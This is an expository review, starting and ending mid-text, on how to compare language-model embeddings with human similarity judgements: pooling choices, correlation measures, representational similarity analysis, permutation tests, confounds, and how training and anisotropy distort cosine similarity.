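The average depends on which senses of the word appear in the sentences. If most of them use *bank* for a financial institution, the average will mostly reflect that sense, although a person rating *bank* and *river* would think of a riverbank. The safest approach is to give the model the same context that people had. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) asked 35 French speakers to sort cards showing prepositions in phrases from a novel, and took the model's vector for each preposition from the same passage.

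### From many tokens to one vector

A text of n tokens has n vectors h₁ to hₙ in each layer. Pooling combines them into one:

- Last-token pooling keeps only hₙ.
- Average pooling takes (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Some researchers give later tokens more weight.
- [CLS] pooling keeps the vector of a special token that BERT and similar models add at the start of every text.

In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, so an average includes vectors that reflect only part of it. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) gives this as the reason last-token pooling is the most common choice for these models. Many encoders built from them add an end-of-text token and use its vector, as *Pooling And Attention* (2024) describes. In BERT, every position can use the whole sentence, so averaging does not have this drawback.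 BERT was also trained to judge from the [CLS] vector whether one sentence followed another, which to some extent favoured summarising the text in that vector.

The last token has access to the whole text, but its vector may not represent every part evenly. *NV-Embed* (2024) warns that this vector can depend too heavily on the final words, and that averaging can dilute an important phrase. According to *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token vectors get sharply worse as texts get longer, while averages hold up better. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) tested two small generative models not trained as encoders, and averaging beat last-token pooling by about 12% at grouping texts by topic. Last-token pooling is therefore safer for an encoder trained to use that token than for an unmodified generative model.

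A prompt can make up for a model's lack of training in producing sentence vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method that puts the sentence in a template ending "means in one word:" and takes the last token's vector. The model has to sum up the sentence to predict the next token, and the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.46 to 0.75. Entering the sentence twice also helps, because every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Researchers should treat the prompt as part of the measurement, because a different wording may bring out a different aspect of the sentence.

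### Three vectors for the same sentence

Two vectors that represent the same sentence can point in very different directions. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared the averaged vector, the [CLS] vector and the vector of one random token for each of 1,000 sentences in each of six languages, using four models of the BERT family. The averaged vector was close to the random token's in all four models. The [CLS] vector was close to the other two only in RoBERTa, and in DeBERTa and Electra it was almost at right angles to them.

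They then tested how much linguistic information each vector holds, using 216 tasks such as detecting whether a verb agrees with its subject. For each task they trained a linear classifier, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The average scores on two groups of tasks were:

| Model | Cosine, averaged and [CLS] | Word forms: averaged | [CLS] | Random token | Syntax: averaged | [CLS] |
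|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | low | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 | 0.752 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa | high | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 | 0.723 | 0.435 |
| DeBERTa | near 0 | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.622 |
| Electra | near 0 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.774 |

In Electra, the two nearly perpendicular vectors performed almost equally well, while in RoBERTa two close vectors performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo say DeBERTa also has perpendicular vectors with similar performance, but its gaps of 0.13 and 0.17 are too wide to count as similar. The random token's vector was also close to the average vector in every model but scored much lower. On tasks about meaning, discourse and reasoning, the average scores differed less. This is weak evidence that the vectors are equally good, because all three had identical scores on many of those tasks, which suggests that the choice of sentence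 vector did not affect the classifier.

Many of RoBERTa's [CLS] scores are almost exactly one third. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced two-way task under macro-averaged F1, a common scoring rule. The classifier may therefore have failed to learn from vectors that did contain the information.

A second experiment supports this reading. Nastase and Merlo used 4,004 sentences with 14 patterns, each a sequence of phrases with particular singulars and plurals, and trained a small neural network to recognise which sentences shared a pattern. With RoBERTa's [CLS] vectors, the network scored 0.79 out of 1. When it was trained on Electra's averaged vectors and tested on Electra's [CLS] vectors, it scored 0.999, so both kinds of vector must encode these patterns in much the same way. With DeBERTa, the network did badly even when it was trained and tested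 on the same kind of vector.

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can encode the same information. Suppose a sentence's averaged vector is (10, 0, x) and its [CLS] vector is (0, 10, x), where x is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. Their cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01, yet a classifier that uses only the third entry can tell from either vector whether the subject is plural. Conversely, the averaged vectors of a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, although they differ in the entry the classifier uses.

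The cosine between different kinds of vector is thus a poor guide to whether they hold the same information. The experiments provide much less evidence about comparing different sentences using one kind of vector, which is how researchers test agreement with people. In the example, all averaged vectors share the entry 10, which raises every cosine but does not necessarily change which pairs rank highest. Nastase and Merlo's subtitle, "the cosine measure need not apply", is broader than their evidence, because they did not compare any cosines with human ratings and left out generative models and encoders trained for similarity.

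### What a study should report

Agarwal (2026) argues in *PoolBench* that studies on detecting concepts such as politeness in a model's vectors differ in several settings at once, so readers can't tell which setting produced a better score. Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules while holding the data and each model's layer fixed. The best rule beat last-token pooling by only 0.016 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing how the concept's direction was calculated made a difference of 0.15.

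Linhardt and colleagues' description of their method covers most of what another researcher would need:

| Setting | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Model | 32 named models, with base and instruction-tuned versions listed separately |
| Input | each word alone, with a start-of-text token where the model requires one; chat format and an empty system prompt for instruction-tuned models |
| Layer and place | every layer, after the attention step, the feed-forward step and in the residual stream |
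| Split words and pooling | last token of the word |
| Adjustment before the cosine | subtract the layer's mean vector over all the words |
| Layer reported | the one with the highest agreement |

A study that uses sentences or prompts should give their exact wording or source and say how many it used for each word. If it averages tokens, it should say whether the average includes special tokens. It should also say where its layer numbering starts, since some researchers count the embeddings that enter the first layer as layer 0. It helps to say whether the vector comes from before or after the final normalisation.

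The order of operations also matters. Taroni and colleagues write that they "averaged and stacked the last four hidden layers" of XLM-RoBERTa-large, which could mean that they averaged the layers together or joined them end to end. Their vectors have 4,096 entries and each layer has 1,024, so they must have joined the four layers. They presumably averaged over the pieces of split words.

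## Scoring the agreement between model and people

Once a researcher has chosen a vector for each word, they can compare the cosine for each pair of words with the pair's human rating. Suppose people rate the six possible pairs of *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *truck* on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model gives the cosines below. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | People | Rank | Cosine | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
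|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, truck | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| cat, dog | 8 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, truck | 3 | 3 | 0.83 | 3 | 0 |
| cat, truck | 2 | 4 | 0.78 | 6 | 4 |
| dog, car | 1.5 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |
| cat, car | 1 | 6 | 0.81 | 4 | 4 |

### Correlation over pairs

The most common score is the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matches people's ranking. For six pairs whose squared rank differences add up to 10, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.71.

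The model orders the pairs fairly well, although every cosine is high. *Cat* and *car* have a cosine of 0.81, not far below the 0.92 of *cat* and *dog*, while people rate the two pairs seven points apart. This doesn't affect the Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, so squaring all the cosines would leave it at 0.71. The correlation measures how closely a model's ranking of pairs matches people's, but not whether a cosine of 0.81 means "similar". Other measures, such as expected calibration error, use the values themselves.

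The Pearson correlation uses the values and measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, 4.08 for the ratings and 0.84 for the cosines. The result is 0.94/√(61.2 × 0.0162) = 0.94, much higher than the Spearman correlation. Two pairs score much higher than the other four in both lists, and this gap largely determines the result. The model's mistakes among the four low pairs have little effect because their cosines all lie within 0.05 of one another. The Pearson correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the cosines, so it stays the same if we add 0.05 to all of them or halve them.

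Pearson correlation makes sense if there is reason to expect a straight-line relationship. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) prefer rank correlation because there is usually no such reason. They also warn that ties can favour crude models. Consider a model that knows only which words are animals and which are vehicles. It gives *cat* and *dog* the same high score as *car* and *truck*, and gives every other pair the same low score. If tied pairs share their average rank, this model's Spearman correlation with people is 0.83, higher than the real model's 0.71. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two crude models of this kind scored higher than the model that had generated the data.

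They recommend Kendall's τ_A for such comparisons. It compares every two pairs to see whether the model and people put them in the same order. The score is the number of same orders minus the number of opposite orders, divided by the number of comparisons. Out of 15 comparisons, the real model gets 11 right and 4 wrong, which gives 0.47. The crude one gets 8 right and ties the other 7, which gives 0.53. The crude model still leads, though by less, so even with τ_A these six pairs give no evidence that the real model captures more than the two categories.

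### Choice accuracy on triplets

For triplet data, Linhardt and colleagues use choice accuracy, the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches that of the majority of people. The model's choice is the word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. They excluded the 16 triplets on which people split evenly, leaving 2,539. Guessing would score about 0.5.

The four example words form 12 triplets, because each word can be the anchor for three different pairs of options. If people choose in line with their ratings, the model matches them on 10 of the 12, a choice accuracy of 0.83. The two mismatches occur when the model selects *car* over *truck* for the anchor *cat*, and *cat* over *dog* for the anchor *car*. The model also reverses the order of the two highest pairs, but this doesn't lower its choice accuracy, because no triplet compares the pair *cat* and *dog* with the pair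 *car* and *truck*. Choice accuracy tests the order of words around each anchor, not whether cosines around different anchors are comparable.

It also gives easy and difficult choices the same weight. Linhardt and colleagues measured human agreement as the difference in votes between the two options divided by the total votes, which is 0.83 for *calculator* over *chopstick* (22 to 2) but 0.17 for *denim* over *pant* (21 to 15). They then tested whether models were also less decisive where people were divided. For each triplet, they took the two options' cosine distances from the anchor (1 minus the cosine) and divided the smaller by the larger. In the example with the anchor *cat*, *dog* and *car* have a ratio of 0.08/0.19 = 0.42, a clear preference, while *car* and *truck* have a ratio of 0.19/0.22 = 0.86, a narrow one. The correlation between people's agreement and the models' decisiveness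 stayed below 0.4. A model may therefore match the majority as often as an individual person does but give little indication of which choices people find hard.

### Representational similarity analysis

A person's idea of a cat does not come as a list of numbers that a researcher could line up with a model's vector. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, offered a way round the same problem in neuroscience, where the units of a model do not correspond one to one with the channels of a brain recording. The method, RSA for short, builds a table of similarities between items for each system and correlates the tables. For the four words, the human ratings fill the upper half of this table and the model's cosines the lower half:

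| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 0.92 | – | 1.5 | 3 |
| car | 0.81 | 0.80 | – | 9 |
| truck | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 | – |

With Spearman correlation, the RSA score is again 0.71, because these are the same six pairs. SimLex-999 has ratings for only selected pairs, whereas RSA requires a value for every pair in a set of items, or n(n − 1)/2 values for n items. Researchers can use RSA with any data that yield such a table, including choices, reaction times and brain recordings. They usually fill the tables with dissimilarities, such as 1 minus the cosine. Using dissimilarities for both the model and people reverses both rankings, so the correlation doesn't change.

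The score must exclude the diagonal of each table, where every word is compared with itself. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* uses a simulation to show that including the diagonal can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data. In the example, filling it in adds four entries that tie for the highest value in both tables, which raises the score from 0.71 to 0.94. For a model whose six cosines had almost no relation to the ratings, the score would rise from 0.03 to 0.78.

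RSA uses only the similarities between vectors, which limits what it can establish about how a model works. Doubling one entry of every vector in one layer of a network and halving the matching weights in the next would change the cosines but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that simple linear networks computing the same function can have quite different similarity tables, unless some further constraint fixes the table. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, report a similar problem in networks trained to encode images. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks trained on known tasks and finds that a few strong features can also dominate a table. A low RSA score therefore does not prove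 that two systems compute different things, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn against inferring a shared mechanism from such a comparison. These objections matter less if the question is only whether a model's similarities match people's.

### Pairs that share a word

The six pairs in the example come from only four vectors, so a poor vector for *cat* distorts three of the six cosines. An ordinary significance test treats each pair as separate evidence and therefore overstates the evidence. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, add that ignoring this dependence makes comparisons between models less efficient. The number of pairs can also make a study seem larger than it is. For example, 40 words form 780 pairs, and each word appears in 39 of them.

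A permutation test deals with this by shuffling words instead of pairs:

1. Compute the correlation between the two tables.
2. Shuffle the word labels of one table, moving each word's row and column together. Pairs that shared a word still share one.
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat many times.
4. Take the share of labellings, counting the real one, that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value.

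Four words have only 24 labellings, so we can try them all. Four of the labellings give a correlation of 0.71 or more, so the p-value is 4/24 = 0.17. Exchanging *cat* with *car* and *dog* with *truck* raises the correlation to 0.83, because the animals still form one close pair and the vehicles the other. If we had shuffled the six cosines freely, as if they were independent, 49 of the 720 orders would have given a correlation of 0.71 or more, for a p-value of 0.07. The correlation of 0.71 is weak evidence by either test, but the free shuffle makes it look stronger than it is.

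Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, and their software requires 20. With larger sets, researchers try a random sample of labellings. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses 1,000 shuffles to compare embeddings of image captions with people's similarity judgements. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses 500 to compare people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and the body with ratings predicted from embeddings. Over the roughly 4.1 million pairs formed by 2,859 words, the tables correlate at 0.54. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but with 500 shuffles plus the real labelling, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. The difference hardly matters for a correlation this strong, though it could for a borderline one.

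A permutation test can show only whether two tables are related. Nili and colleagues point out that it can't show that one model matches people better than another, because shuffling simulates the case where neither model matches them. To compare two models, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw words at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as before. They leave out entries that pair a word with itself and recompute both models' scores. They then repeat the process to see how much the difference between the scores varies.

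Drawing new samples of people as well tests whether the result would hold for other raters. But Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, found that sampling people and words together counts random noise three times. Their correction combines three estimates of the variance:

corrected variance = 2(V_people + V_words) − V_both

Suppose differences between people contribute a variance of 2, differences between words 3 and noise 1, so that the true total is 6. Sampling only people gives 2 + 1 = 3, sampling only words gives 3 + 1 = 4, and sampling both gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The correction yields 2(3 + 4) − 8 = 6. (The formula is approximate for small samples.)

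### Removing a confound

Two tables can also agree for reasons unrelated to meaning. Common words may have similar vectors simply because they are common, and if the pairs that people rate as similar also tend to be alike in frequency, the model gains credit for tracking frequency. A partial correlation estimates the agreement that remains once frequency has been taken into account. The researcher builds a third table showing how close each pair of words is in frequency, and computes

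r(people, model | frequency) = (r_pm − r_pf · r_mf) / √((1 − r_pf²)(1 − r_mf²))

where r_pm is the correlation between people and model, and r_pf and r_mf are their correlations with the frequency table. If closeness in frequency correlated at 0.5 with the ratings in the example and at 0.6 with the cosines, the partial correlation would be (0.714 − 0.30)/√(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.60. Frequency would account for some of the original 0.71, but most of the agreement would remain.

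For sentences, the usual confound is shared wording, so the third table holds the proportion of words each pair has in common. But sentences that share words often do mean similar things, so controlling for the overlap can also remove agreement about meaning. Researchers can avoid this by writing test sentences whose word overlap does not predict how similar their meanings are. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Either way, researchers can control only for confounds they have thought of and measured.

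### Choosing the layer on separate data

Reporting only the best layer's score inflates the result, especially when the test has few triplets. Suppose that each of a model's 24 layers would match people on 78% of triplets in the long run. On a test of 2,539 triplets, chance typically moves each layer's score by about 0.8 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 80%. With only 100 triplets, it would score about 86%. Real layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller. Linhardt and colleagues chose the best layer using the same triplets they used for testing, but with so many triplets the effect on their published scores is probably small.

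Choosing the layer on separate data avoids the inflation, but the data must be split by word. If a researcher assigned pairs to the two sets at random, *cat* and *dog* might be used to choose the layer and *cat* and *car* to test it, so any peculiarity of the vector for *cat* would affect both sets. Splitting by word loses data, since dividing 40 words into two groups of 20 leaves 190 pairs within each group and discards the 400 pairs between the groups.

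Cross-validation recovers some of the loss by using each group in turn as the test set and averaging the scores. Schütt and colleagues use two groups for small sets of items and up to five for sets of 40 or more. They also split the raters, so that a setting chosen to suit some raters is tested on others. The same rule applies to anything a researcher chooses because it scores well, including the pooling method and the prompt.

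### Figurative language and a human baseline

RSA can also compare answers instead of internal vectors. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 240 sentences in six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were ordinary examples, such as "Just bite the bullet", and half were altered versions that lost the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet". Each sentence came with 40 questions about its meaning and tone, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of 211 students rated about 32 sentences, so each sentence had roughly 28 raters. GPT-4 and three smaller models answered all 9,600 combinations of sentence and question.

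Each sentence thus had a vector of 40 ratings from people and another from each model. Bollepally and colleagues compared them in two ways. For the "surface" score, they averaged the ratings over all the sentences in a category and computed the Pearson correlation between people's 40 averages and the model's. For RSA, they computed the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every two sentences' vectors and correlated the resulting tables. They ran everything with two prompts, the second of which insisted on a rating from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason. The overall results were:

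| Model | Surface, first prompt | Surface, second prompt | RSA, first prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

RSA scores are lower than surface scores for three of the four models. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can hide different underlying representations. But the study never examined the models' internal vectors, and both scores come from the same ratings. A simpler explanation is that averaging hides errors. If people give one idiom a 9 for positivity and another a 1, while a model does the reverse, both average 5 and the surface score shows perfect agreement on that question. RSA keeps the sentences separate, so it can detect when a model confuses them. It is also more affected by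 chance, because ratings of one sentence vary more than the average for a whole category.

The human baseline should show how much of the gap is due to such variation. Bollepally and colleagues divided the participants at random into two groups and ran the same analyses between them. They report RSA correlations between the groups of 0.95 to 1.00 in the part of the study with the first prompt, and 0.75 to 0.85 in the part with the second. Only the instructions to the models differed between the two parts, so the baseline should have been nearly the same in both. GPT-4's 0.64 is far below the higher range but much closer to the lower one. The models do appear to fall short of human agreement, but the size of the gap is unclear from this study.

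Differences between categories were more consistent, with models generally agreeing best with people on conventional and emotional sentences and less well on idioms, humour and slang. Llama's RSA correlation for sarcasm was 0.007 with the first prompt. Bollepally and colleagues also compared three Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found that agreement did not improve steadily with size. The RSA correlation for slang rose from 0.43 to 0.69 between the 27- and 31-billion-parameter models, but the correlation for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The three models belong to different generations, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from other differences in design and training.

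### What drives the match for concrete and abstract nouns

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) used RSA on embeddings and then tried to find out what explained the agreement. They suspected concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive (high for *table*, low for *justice*).

They chose 40 German nouns, which form 9,880 triplets. Forty people each picked the odd one out in 247 triplets, so every triplet received one judgement. Any two nouns appear together in 38 triplets, once with each of the other nouns. The similarity of two nouns was the share of those 38 triplets in which people picked the third noun as the odd one out. For example, if they picked the third noun in 19 of the 38, the similarity was 0.5. The same people later rated each noun's concreteness from 1 to 9.

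Iaia and colleagues used cosine distances between each model's static vectors. For BERT and GPT-2, these were the embeddings that enter the first layer, averaged over the pieces when a word was split. The Spearman correlations with the human table were 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText (another static model), 0.37 for BERT large, 0.24 for BERT base and 0.14 for GPT-2. The low scores for BERT and GPT-2 are weak evidence about those models as a whole, because the test left out all their contextual layers.

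A table of differences in concreteness correlated at 0.53 with the human table after Iaia and colleagues had controlled for word frequency, length and spelling. The matching figures for the models ran from 0.06 for GPT-2 to 0.30 for fastText. Concreteness was therefore present in people's choices and in most of the embeddings, but this alone does not show how much it contributed to the match between them. To measure that, they removed it from the embeddings:

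1. Using 771 embeddings (716 for word2vec), train a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness rating.
2. Predict the vectors of the 40 test nouns in the same way.
3. Subtract each predicted vector from the real one, leaving the part that concreteness does not linearly explain.
4. Rebuild the model's table from these remainders and correlate it with the human table again.

The correlations fell by 20.6% on average. Word2vec's fell the most, by 26%, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing frequency, length or spelling changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

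Concreteness was the most important feature Iaia and colleagues tested, and they conclude that it critically drives the match. But about four fifths of the average correlation remained after its removal. Applying the partial correlation formula to the published word2vec figures gives a similar result, with the correlation falling only from 0.53 to about 0.47 after controlling for concreteness. Most of the agreement must come from something else, or from aspects of concreteness that a linear method cannot remove.

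The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness. Iaia and colleagues took them from the group of related words in which concreteness varied most, and picked 16 of the 40 because they were especially concrete or abstract. They kept word length within a narrow range, so it could have little effect. Concreteness might have mattered less in a set that mixed animals, tools and emotions.

The weakest correlations, such as the one between word frequency and fastText, may also be due to chance. Iaia and colleagues mark correlations as low as 0.08 as significant, which is about the threshold an ordinary test gives for 780 independent pairs. But these pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same 40 nouns, and Iaia and colleagues describe no test that shuffles the nouns.

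## How training and geometry distort the cosine

The cosine of two vectors depends on the training method and on how all the model's vectors are distributed in the space, as well as on meaning. Some of these influences raise every cosine by about the same amount, which barely affects a Spearman correlation with human ratings, but others change which pairs rank highest.

### Cosines that training leaves open

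Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that two versions of a model can make identical predictions and still have different cosines. They study matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems, and also describe word2vec as a matrix factorisation model. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns. Each row of B is an item's embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has chosen, and its dot product with an item's embedding predicts the user's interest in that item.

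Training minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by a number λ, penalises large values, which discourages the model from fitting chance patterns. Both terms depend only on the product ABᵀ. Let D be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column by its own factor. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ changes the cosines between items but not the predictions, because D and D⁻¹ cancel in the product.

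Two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. A user with the embedding (3, 1) has a dot product of 4 with the first item and 2 with the second. If the items' first entries are multiplied by 2 and their second entries by 0.5, and the user's entries are divided by the same factors, the items become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) and the user becomes (1.5, 2). The dot products are still 4 and 2, but the cosine between the items rises to 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88. Swapping the two factors would have made it about −0.88.

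The effect is most extreme in the full-rank model, where k equals the number of items. One permitted choice of D puts all the item embeddings at right angles to one another, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Another choice gives the same predictions but quite different cosines. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that three rescalings of the same 50-dimensional model produced very different item cosines.

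The freedom disappears if the penalty applies to the two matrices separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Suppose one axis adds 1 to each of the two squared sizes in the penalty, for a total of 2. Doubling the axis in B and halving it in A would raise the total to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so the rescaled version is no longer a solution. The solution is now unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines from this solution are the best guide to meaning.

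They prove their results only for linear models and don't test deep networks, but they expect those to have similar or worse problems because training penalises different layers in different ways. Some parts of a transformer can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. For example, the output matrix that follows an attention head's values could cancel any rescaling of their entries. The residual stream is more constrained because models usually normalise the whole vector before each step. Enlarging one entry then shrinks the others, and adjusting the next matrix cannot exactly undo this.

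A trained model's cosines can still be meaningful despite these distortions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the cosines between attention values agreed fairly well with human ratings. But a model can predict well without having meaningful cosines, so researchers have to check them against human judgements.

### Training on the unit sphere

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault, not the cosine. Bouhsine claims that if training requires every item embedding to have length 1, any rescaling of the axes would change the length of at least one embedding. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training would not help, because the cosine formula already does that, and by then the arbitrary scaling factors have changed the vectors' directions.

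The proof has a gap because Bouhsine overlooks that an increase on one axis can cancel a decrease on another. A rescaling is permitted if each item's squared entries still add up to 1, which Bouhsine takes to mean that every item must have a zero on every rescaled axis. For example, the items (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707) have squared entries of 0.5. Multiplying the squares by 1.5 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second gives 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1. The items become (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.866, 0.5), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.5. If A is rescaled inversely, every prediction stays the same.

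A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would rise to 1.22. The result therefore holds for items in general position, meaning that they are numerous and varied enough to prevent such coincidences. The axes can also be rotated before they are rescaled, and ruling out every combination of rotation and rescaling takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items in k dimensions. That is 3 items in two dimensions and 1,275 in 50, which is more than the 1,000 in Steck and colleagues' simulation.

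Rescaling preserves only the dot products between users and items. In the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1), applying the same D to both items raises their dot product from 0 to 3.75. This contradicts Bouhsine's further statement that applying the same D to two items preserves their dot product.

The practical advice to train with the cosine still holds despite these errors. Contrastive training computes an encoder's loss from the cosines, so a rescaling that changed the cosines would normally change the loss too. Most generative models have no such constraint. Even if training determines the cosines, they may not match human judgement.

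### Anisotropy

A model's vectors are anisotropic if they point in a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated items have a high cosine. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101 = 0.99, all of which comes from the first entry. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

High cosines do little harm if the shared part is the same in every vector, since the order of the pairs may stay the same. A shared part that varies in size is worse. A third vector, (3, 1, 0), has the same last two entries as (10, 1, 0), but their cosine is 0.975, lower than the 0.990 between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which share only the first entry. If the last two entries carry the meaning, the cosine ranks an unrelated pair above a pair of synonyms.

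*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older, non-transformer model. The paper averaged the cosines between random words from different sentences. This average would be about 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The only layer without anisotropy was ELMo's input layer, whose vectors do not depend on context.

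A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random pairs. If two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh subtracted the random average for each layer, and researchers still do this. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that unrelated questions had an average cosine above 0.90 in several Qwen models, and subtracted each model's average before comparing models.

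### A few dominant dimensions

Anisotropy can come from very few of a vector's entries, or dimensions. Each dimension adds its own term to the dot product, so we can calculate its contribution to the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimension that contributed most, recomputed the cosines and squared their correlation with the originals. A result near 1 means the removal made little difference to which pairs were close. The transformers' vectors had 768 dimensions, and the two static models, word2vec and GloVe, had vectors with 300.

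| Model | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | Squared correlation after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |

In this layer of BERT, a single dimension largely determined which tokens counted as similar. GPT-2's top dimension accounted for most of the average cosine but much less of the differences between pairs, as expected of a nearly constant component. However, removing GPT-2's top three dimensions reduced the squared correlation to 0.232.

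Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not have the largest effect on the predictions. Their values correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so in these models the cosine of two tokens could depend more on their positions than on their meanings.

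### Frequent words

BERT's cosines also tend to be too low for common words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, either in one sense or in two. For example, *carry* has different senses in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". They counted a pair as having the same sense if the cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged that 54% had the same sense, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold.

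The effect also appeared in a second dataset, where people had rated two words in context from 1 to 10. At the same human rating, pairs of frequent words had lower cosines than pairs of rarer ones. The effect on overall agreement was small, though. Cosines alone explained 44.3% of the variance in the ratings, and adding word frequency raised this to 44.6%.

Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that the vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere enclosing the ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, which would spread their vectors too. In a smaller set of words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in the radius, the number of senses alone 45%, and both together 58%. Much of the explained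 variance is therefore shared, but frequency explains some that the number of senses does not. These results are for BERT, and newer models may differ.

### Newer models

Extreme anisotropy persists in many current models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann tested 21 generative models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that random vectors had average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, 2026). *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports high average cosines in three code models, even in the layer where each model's average was lowest. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared comments using DeBERTa and two sentence encoders, BGE and mpnet. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, which replaces attention with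 a running state that it updates at every token, on ten sentences about unrelated topics.

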